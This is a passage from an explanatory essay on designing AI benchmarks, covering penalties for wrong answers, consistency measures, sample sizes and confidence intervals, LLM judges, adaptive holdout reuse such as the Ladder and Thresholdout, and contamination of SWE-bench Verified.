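A second difficulty is that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to take penalties into account when they are stated and still guess when unsure if a pupil asks a question without stating one, as Kalai and colleagues partly concede. I would want the authority to run its test with and without instructions about penalties, since the version without them is closer to what pupils will experience.

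Penalties for wrong answers can also make models too cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models described the same share of topics correctly, 38.8%, but Llama-3.1-8B did plainly better overall because it abstained more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, against 58.7% for Gemma-2-9B. But three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half the questions or more, and a tutor that did this would be of little use. Scoring by expected points discourages needless abstention, because a model that is 90% sure scores more on average by answering under any penalty below 9. On hard questions, though, a model that never answers can outscore most others. With penalties of 3 or 9, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero without the consistency check, while abstaining on every question would have scored zero.

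Specialised hallucination tests had penalised errors for years, and a new one that appeared soon after the 2025 paper did too. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. They had an automated agent write 6,000 difficult questions and, citing Kalai and colleagues, took off a point for each error. Only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% and scored highest because it made fewer errors. Anthropic has since reported a similar "net score", with one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one.

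Some models have become more careful. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it didn't get right. By spring 2026, the later Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 17%, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the leaderboard contributed to Grok's improvement.

The larger reform has made less progress. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0 of its main index gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, while its version of Humanity's Last Exam still grades answers as right or wrong. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues warned about, a small hallucination component competing with many tests that reward guessing.

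The split also changes how confident a model must be to gain by guessing. Consider a model that gets 40% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and abstains on the rest. Under the index's weights, answering one more question raises its expected total if it is more than about 45% sure of the answer. For a model that gets 70% right, the threshold is about 63%. The original rule, with its 1-point penalty, sets the threshold at 50% for every model, so it is easier to explain and to state in the question.

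### Average success or consistency

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. An average score doesn't show this variation. For example, a model with a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any try has the same expected score as a model that always solves the same 90 and always fails the other 10.

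| | Average on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scattered at random | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Errors always on the same problems | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call these three measures pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4. The models tie on pass@1, but pass@4 and pass^4 rank them in opposite orders. Pass@4, which counts success in at least one of four tries, is sensible when somebody can easily check the results. A programmer, for example, can run automatic tests on four versions of a program and keep one that works. A pupil asks once and often can't tell whether the answer is right, so pass^4 is more relevant for a tutor.

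In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently 18 models solved 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each could solve at least one task in every family within four tries. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, which suggests that they mostly failed by using abilities they had unreliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest family measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

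The researchers kept an original task only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This selection lowers scores, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It may also lower scores more for the five screening models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, than for models released later.

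The variants matter because a developer can raise a model's consistency on repeated questions without teaching it anything, by making its answers less random. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it may always solve a problem it used to solve 60% of the time and always fail one it used to solve 40% of the time. Changing the details of a question tests whether the model can solve that kind of problem reliably. Strict consistency scores also fall sharply after a single mistake, so they need enough questions that chance doesn't determine how models rank.

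### Counting the cost of an answer

A developer can also raise a score by using more computing power. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem, and its tries are independent, at least two of three tries will be right 78.4% of the time. Taking the majority answer therefore adds more than 8 points and roughly triples the cost. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment also called the model three times per question, and the researchers did not adjust for cost when they compared results. Extra computing helps some tasks more than others. On Humanity's First Exam, where visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

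If a leaderboard leaves out cost, developers have a reason to keep spending as long as another point is worth the money to them, and buyers may find the winning model too expensive to use. Jackson and colleagues publish the cost of running each model on AA-Omniscience alongside its score, because models can produce very different amounts of reasoning text for the same questions. With both figures, a buyer can rule out any model that costs more than another and scores no better.

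Dividing cost by the number of right answers can favour a nearly useless model. Suppose one tutor solves 90% of problems at 2p per attempt and another solves 30% at 0.3p per attempt. The weaker tutor costs 1p per right answer and the stronger one about 2.2p. But if a right answer is worth 10p to the authority and a wrong one is worth nothing, the stronger tutor yields a net value of 9p − 2p = 7p per problem, compared with 3p − 0.3p = 2.7p for the weaker. Counting the harm done by wrong answers would widen the gap. This calculation requires a price for a right answer, and other buyers will choose different prices, so it is better to report score and cost separately on a public leaderboard.

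## Choosing the number of questions and labels

A test score is an estimate. If the school authority had written a different set of word problems of the same kind, the same tutor would have scored a little higher or lower, and this difference tends to be smaller when the test has more problems. Suppose the authority expands its test from 100 problems to 500, and one tutor solves 400.

Each answer scores 1 or 0. When a tutor has probability p of solving a problem, the variance of its score on that problem is p(1 − p), which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging 500 independent answers divides the variance by 500. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far the score typically falls from the tutor's true accuracy:

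√(0.16/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points on either side of 80%. The authority would need 2,000 problems to halve the interval's width, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second tutor is also about 80% accurate. If each tutor answered a different set of 500 problems, the variances of the two scores would add, and the interval for the difference would be ±5.0 points. When both answer the same problems, their results tend to agree, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. If the question-level results have correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.16 × (1 − r)/500. With r = 0.7, the interval shrinks to ±2.7 points.

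Pairing helps because a problem that both tutors solve or both fail doesn't help decide which is better. If their results were unrelated, the tutors would disagree on about 160 of the 500 problems. With a correlation of 0.7, they disagree on only 48, so chance has less effect on the comparison.

To choose the size of a test in advance, a designer needs its power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of questions required is

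n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on one question and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

| | Interval for the difference, 500 questions | Questions needed to detect a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | ±5.0 points | about 25,000 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | ±3.5 points | about 12,600 |
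| Paired, correlation 0.7 | ±2.7 points | about 7,500 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic when each model answers each question once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

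Few benchmarks are close to these sizes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends at least 1,000 questions for new ones, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That figure should be about 730 because the example contains an arithmetic error. The advice is still sensible, since the authority's right-or-wrong scores would require about 840 questions at a correlation of 0.7 and 1,400 at 0.5.

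A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once. Comparing six equally good models two at a time takes 15 comparisons, and a 5% false-alarm rate for each would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore pairs the models' results on the same questions and corrects for the number of comparisons.

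### Related questions and repeated runs

The formulas above treat every question as independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school word problems from templates. When Qiu drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across repeated draws was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula gave intervals of about the same width in both cases, and in the second case its 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

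Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten variants per template give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7. By this formula, the 100 problems carry about as much information as 100 / 7.7 ≈ 13 independent ones. The loss is smaller when a group's questions vary more. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

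After a test, an analyst can calculate clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results within each group. Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Such corrections need many groups, because a test drawn from one or two projects contains almost no evidence about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier models' results. Ten earlier SWE-bench submissions were enough to predict the increase in standard deviation for a typical new submission to within 3%, if the tasks came from at least two projects.

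Another part of the noise comes from the randomness in a model's answers. Averaging several runs per problem reduces this part but not the noise from the choice of problems. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. The choice of problems then contributes a variance of 1/12 and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Two runs per problem cut the total by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. The authority should also treat 100 problems with five runs each as 100 observations, not 500.

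Extra runs often help more in comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging over runs, by 8 points with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 points with both.

Miller advises against making a model's answers less random as a substitute for averaging repeated runs. In a true-or-false version of the example above, always giving the most likely answer removes the variation between runs but triples the variance from the choice of problems, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is then exactly as noisy as before, and averaging more runs doesn't reduce the noise.

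Analysts often leave out some of these sources of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Small tests

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few questions, this approximation can fail badly. If a tutor solves all of 20 problems, the estimated standard error is zero, which would mean that 20 problems are enough to be certain the tutor is perfect. If it solves 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

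*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of models with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test's own results, also performed poorly.

One recommended method is the Wilson interval, which has a simple formula and never goes outside 0 to 100%. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same answer for the perfect score. At 500 questions and 80% accuracy, the endpoints of the Wilson interval differ from those of the ordinary interval by only about 0.2 points, so a designer can use the Wilson interval for every test.

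For small paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between models. A quick alternative is the sign test, which uses only the problems that only one of the models solved. In the authority's original test, North's model beat South's by 78 to 74. That gap could have come from ten such problems, with North's model solving seven and South's three. Two equally good models would split ten problems at least that unevenly 34% of the time.

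### Choosing questions to suit the model

Large tests are also expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) quotes a cost of over $10,000 to put a single commercial model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to use fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones. In the version that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

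P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, so a model whose ability θ equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. The designer estimates a and b for every question from earlier models' answers. For a new model, the designer keeps those values fixed and finds the θ that best fits its answers.

A question provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a question the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units and one it has a 95% chance of solving provides 0.0475, so the first provides about as much information as five of the second. Adaptive tests use this formula to choose each question based on the answers so far. In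 *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), for example, every model answers ten starting questions, then a program estimates its ability and picks the remaining question that would provide the most information.

*tinyBenchmarks* estimated models' accuracy on all of MMLU from 100 selected questions, less than 1% of the total, with an average error under 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models with similar scores.

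All of these shortcuts assume that the questions that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for new ones. Suppose every earlier tutor struggled with fractions, and South has trained its new tutor heavily on them. The tutor solves a few fraction problems rated very hard in the calibration, the estimate of its ability jumps, and the authority concludes that it is excellent at geometry without testing it on any geometry problems. *tinyBenchmarks* warns that a related method, which predicts success on some questions from success on others, can be unreliable for models that specialise in one field.

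Models stronger than any in the calibration set cause a different problem, because the data can't show whether a question that no earlier model solved was slightly too hard for them or has a wrong answer key. Calibration data are also scarce. An exam board can use results from thousands of pupils, but a study of medical knowledge cited in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) had 38 models. A sensible precaution is to give each new model some randomly chosen questions as well, and to distrust the estimated ability if it predicts those results badly.

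### How many people should label each item

A word problem has an answer key, but a person has to judge whether a pupil's working shows a misconception. People make mistakes, so designers often collect three or more labels per item and use the majority label. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that this is usually wasteful when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories.

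Suppose the authority is comparing two programs that flag misconceptions. One is right 85% of the time and the other 80%, and their errors are independent. The authority can pay for 1,500 labels from teachers who are each right 80% of the time.

| | One label on each of 1,500 items | Three labels on each of 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final label | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected lead of the better program | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
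| Standard error of the lead | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Chance that the better program wins | about 98% | about 95% |

When the programs disagree, a wrong label gives the point to the wrong program. If labels are right with probability q, the true lead of 5 points shrinks to 5 × (2q − 1). Taking the majority of three labels per item makes the measured lead about a third larger, but the same total number of labels then covers only a third as many items, which makes the standard error 73% larger.

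The proof covers large budgets, and a numerical search of nearly five billion cases with smaller budgets found no exception. The result can fail if labels are wrong more often on items where the better program is right, or if new items are expensive to obtain. It also applies only to deciding which program is better. With single labels, the 85% program would score about 71%, so an authority that needs to know a program's accuracy should pay for better labels. Dorner and Hardt still suggest collecting several labels per item on a small first batch, to find out whether the instructions are ambiguous.

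### Using a model as the judge

Expert labels are expensive, so many designers use a language model as a judge to mark the answers. The judge's mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks a model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. One model is right on those 80 and five more, and a better model is right on the same 80 and ten more. The judge also accepts both models' wrong answers, because they match its own, so it gives the first model 95 and the better one 90.

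Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge answers correctly. They also scored ten leading models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that was 79% accurate on MMLU, and the resulting ranking was very different from the correct one.

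Prediction-powered inference corrects for a judge's bias with a small number of expert labels. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 explanations. Teachers mark another 200, chosen at random, and pass 77% of them, while the judge passes 84% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is about 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 7 = 78%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it noisy. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its marks are uninformative. With the best weight, the estimate is never noisier than one based on the teachers' marks alone.

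How much labelling this saves depends on the correlation r between the judge's marks and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²), no matter how many answers it marks. No other unbiased method does better with right-or-wrong marks and random sampling. They also show that r² is at most ½ when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, so such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

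High agreement with experts doesn't by itself show that a judge is useful. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time but provides no information. To be really useful, a judge has to identify the model's mistakes and make fewer mistakes than the model does. If it makes half as many, the maximum saving in expert labels rises from twofold to fourfold.

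In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' replies, right-or-wrong marks from the judge reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when strong judges marked a much weaker model. Those judges, such as GPT-4, are now old, but the limit also applies to newer pairs because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it is marking. A designer can exceed this limit when judging is much easier than doing the task. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), corrected judges have the greatest advantage over expert-only marking when the evaluated model is right about half the time.

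*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction estimated on one model's answers may not hold for another's. The authority should therefore have teachers mark a sample of every tutor's answers. Otherwise, a judge's leniency towards North's style could decide the contract.

### How noise changes incentives

Noise also affects which improvements developers find worth making. Suppose the contract is worth £1 million to whichever company scores higher, and North and South start level. North could spend £400,000 to make its tutor one point more accurate. On the 500-problem test, with a correlation of 0.7, that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 76%. The improvement would be worth about £260,000, so North wouldn't make it. On a test of 7,500 problems, North would almost certainly win with the same improvement, so it would be worth nearly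 £500,000, more than it costs.

If North improved its tutor anyway, South would still win the smaller contest nearly a quarter of the time by luck. Developers can also increase their chances of a lucky score, for example by entering many versions of a model and keeping the best result.

The authority could refuse to act on any lead smaller than the margin of error. On the 500-problem test, it would then act on a true one-point improvement only about 11% of the time. Every lead it acted on would be at least 2.7 points, which would greatly exaggerate the improvement. *evalci* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found many standard language test sets were too small to reliably detect gains of the size that papers claimed on them.

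More questions reduce the problem, but a one-point difference in accuracy may matter too little to pupils to justify writing 7,500 questions. The authority could instead announce in advance that it will treat leads within the margin of error as ties and break them using teachers' marks for explanations. Luck on the word problems would then decide fewer contracts, and closely matched developers would have a reason to improve their explanations.

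## Reusing the same test many times

A developer that submits many versions of a model and keeps the best score is relying on luck. If it also uses each score to decide what to submit next, it can raise its score much further without improving the model. A holdout is test data that developers don't see while they build their models. Adaptive reuse means using the same holdout repeatedly while letting earlier scores influence later submissions.

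### How feedback wears out a test

Suppose the authority has a test of 10,000 questions and 1,000 models take it. If the developers finish every model before they see any score, the usual statistics apply. The probability that one model's score is more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of questions. For k models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most

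2k exp(−2ε²n).

This equals 5% when ε = √(ln(40,000)/20,000) ≈ 0.023, so with 95% probability all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. With a million models, the margin would be only 3.0 points, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of k.

When scores influence later submissions, the calculation has to cover every model a developer might have entered. A score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, and each could lead to a different next model, so the number of possible models can multiply by 10,001 with every round. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of submissions, k. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case error is then of order √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 submissions, this is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, or 32 percentage points. This figure leaves out a constant multiplier, so it indicates the rough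 size of the worst-case error, not an exact limit.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces errors on this scale. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the developer knows nothing about the subject. The developer submits 1,000 lists of random answers, whose scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. It keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50%, which are right 50.4% of the time on average, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each list contains very little information about the hidden answers, but the vote combines that information, so the final submission scores about 57%, even though the developer would still score 50% on new questions.

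This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher who tries hundreds of small changes, keeps those that raise the score and combines them is doing something similar, although some of the changes will be real improvements.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release fewer scores. The designer chooses a margin, say 1 point, and the leaderboard's software scores each submission privately. If the score beats the best published score by more than the margin, the software rounds it to the nearest point and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise the developer sees only the old best score.

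| Submission | Score on the test | Score needed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | none | 76% |
| 2 | 75.1% | above 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 76.9% | above 77% | 76% |
| 4 | 78.2% | above 77% | 78% |
| 5 | 78.9% | above 79% | 78% |

The developer can't tell that its third submission did better than its second, so it can't combine small lucky gains. Random submissions seldom set new records, because each record makes the next one harder to reach by luck.

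The proof again counts possible histories. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, so in most rounds people learn only that it hasn't changed. With a suitable margin, the published score differs from the true accuracy of the best model so far by at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. Ignoring constants, this is about 12 points for 1,000 submissions to the 10,000-question test and 13 points for a million. For a million submissions, √(k/n) would be 1,000 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

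A guarantee of 12 points covers the worst case, but it is little help in choosing between close rivals. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n), or about 2.6 points here, and they leave open where the best possible guarantee lies between the two figures. The Ladder did better in their experiments than its guarantee suggests. When they ran the random-answer attack on a test of 4,000 labels, the Ladder's published score stayed within the range that chance would explain, while the scores on a leaderboard that published every result became badly inflated. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on predicting the quality of photographs, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

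The experiments used a version that calculates the margin as one standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the previous best. For two tutors near 80% accuracy whose results have a correlation of 0.7, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 questions.

A developer can get round the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own published best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version, which keeps one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. The Ladder also gives developers less reason to submit small improvements. The fifth submission in the example may be a real improvement of 0.7 points, but the published best will not change until the developer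 improves it further.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to protect a holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout. It gives feedback from the holdout only when a developer has overfitted, meaning that the model does better on the data used to build it than on new data of the same kind.

Suppose the authority publishes 5,000 practice problems and keeps 5,000 similar ones as the holdout. It sets a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 100 corrections. North's tutor scores 84% on the practice problems and 82% on the holdout. The gap is below the threshold, so the algorithm returns the practice score of 84%, and North learns only that the two scores roughly agree. North then drills the tutor on the practice problems until it scores 95%, but its holdout score is 83%. This gap exceeds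 the threshold, so the algorithm returns the holdout score with a little random noise, perhaps 82.6%, and deducts one correction from the budget. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. In a holdout, the questions take the place of the people. If no single question has much influence on the feedback, a developer can learn from it only what would also hold for other questions from the same source, which is what the authority wants. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more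 slowly than the square of that size.

They demonstrated the danger using data with 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict new labels correctly more than half the time. An analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most closely related to the labels, used the holdout to confirm each relationship, and then tested the combined predictor on the same holdout. Its accuracy appeared to be over 63%. With Thresholdout, the false result disappeared. When the researchers planted 20 attributes that really were related to the labels, the analyst could still find a good predictor. The experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

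Most language-model benchmarks have no practice set from the same source as the test, which makes the method harder to apply. But the proof requires only some initial estimate to check, so a developer could submit its own prediction of its model's score instead.

### Why the old benchmarks survived

The worst-case formula implies that popular test sets should have become useless long ago. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 10,000 test images. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it, and each paper may have involved many unreported tries.

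Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to check for such damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. They considered three possible causes: adaptation to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the tests, and chance. Chance could account for only about a point. To separate the other two, they compared older models with newer ones. The newer models came after more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most if adaptation had caused the drop, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best recent one fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

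Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Selecting the easiest images from their pool almost restored the original ImageNet scores. But a harder test also spreads strong models further apart, which could hide a small amount of overfitting.

A study of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, mostly avoids that problem. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, used for a leaderboard, and a private part that decides the winner. The division is usually random, so the two parts are equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. The large gaps came from competitions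 with obvious defects, such as a public test set of 90 examples, or brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its researchers were "deeply surprised" by the result.

Researchers have offered several explanations, which probably work together:

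- Models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Similar models share the same good or bad luck, so a thousand of them give chance far fewer opportunities than a thousand unrelated ones. For models fixed in advance, taking similarity into account roughly quadrupled the number that ImageNet could reliably test.
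- Researchers mostly build on results that clearly beat the previous best and ignore the rest. In effect, they run the Ladder on themselves, as Blum and Hardt point out.
- Researchers make limited use of results from far in the past, so they don't combine a thousand old scores as the attack does.
- Many tests have many possible answers. In a yes-or-no test, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it reveals very little.

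None of these would stop a developer that set out to inflate its score. The Kaggle evidence is also weaker on this point, because competitors knew that the private part would decide the prize and so had little to gain from an inflated public score, unlike a company that advertises its public score. Automated searches can also overfit without any such motive. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied programs that try many settings of a learning algorithm on the same validation data, and found that this did some harm in about 40% of runs.

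### Contamination and retirement

Adaptive reuse leaks a test through its scores, a little at a time. Contamination leaks the questions and answers themselves.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how this can end a benchmark. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault in a public project, and hidden automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 tasks for quality. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting them.

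The first reason was faulty marking. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests checked for details that weren't in the task description. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it used any other name. The faulty tasks made up at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

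The second reason was contamination. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

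The two faults made each other worse. If a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a capable model that has never seen the task will usually fail, while a model that has memorized the published fix can pass. Contamination thus affected the ranking as well as the scores. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. The company competes on this benchmark, but it included its own model among the contaminated ones.

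OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks took their tasks from the records of real software projects, whose programmers wrote tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

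A lower score on newly written questions doesn't prove contamination, since the new questions may be harder. Models finished before the original test was published can't have seen it, so their scores on both tests help show how much harder the new questions are. Suppose these older tutors lose 5 points on average when the authority replaces its 500 problems, while North's new tutor loses 14. Harder questions don't explain the extra 9 points. If the tutors' results have a correlation of 0.7 on each test, chance accounts for only about ±3.8 points when comparing North's drop with that of one older tutor. The larger drop could come from memorised answers or from heavy practice on the old style of question, so the authority would still have to look at which problems North's tutor got right.

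Putting test files behind a password and including canary strings takes little effort, and OpenAI recommends both. Canary strings are unusual pieces of text that model developers can search for when they remove test material from their training data. These measures work only if developers cooperate and nobody copies the questions elsewhere without the string.

A retired test can still be useful. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises organisers of repeated competitions to keep several test sets and, after each round, turn the old one into a validation set, which developers may use freely for tuning. Organisers can also keep publishing results with a warning. The research group Epoch AI still has a page for *SWE-bench Verified*, now labelled "Flawed", and runs the 484 tasks that work reliably on its own systems. A designer should at least examine the questions that the best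 models fail, because once most of those are faulty, higher scores no longer mean better models.

### Tests that keep changing

A more ambitious approach is to renew the test continually. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for questions that the current best model gets wrong and add them to the data, which developers then use to build a new model. The benchmark is meant to become harder as models improve.

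Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study the limits of this approach in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They assume that developers can always build a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, and that annotators can find all of its errors. The second model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and the first model's errors, and the third on an equal mixture of the original data and both earlier models' errors. The final answer is a majority vote of the three models.

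The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong. The first model is wrong on a share ε of the original questions. Those errors make up half of the second model's data, so the second model can repeat at most a share 2ε of them, and both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all questions. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. These add up to at most 11ε², so if each model can reach 1% error, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

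Adding more rounds may not reduce the error further. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error stays above ε²/8, no matter how many rounds there are or how the designer weights the data. As the data accumulate, a new model can stay within its permitted error and still fail on questions that an earlier model got right. A more complicated design, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, lowers the guaranteed error to order ε³ but needs nine rounds of data collection.

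Wrong labels make this problem worse. No model can reliably match a random label, so annotators who search for questions that models fail keep finding mislabelled ones, which eventually make up a large share of the data. Similarly, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a fixed test, found that most of the tasks a strong model kept failing were faulty.

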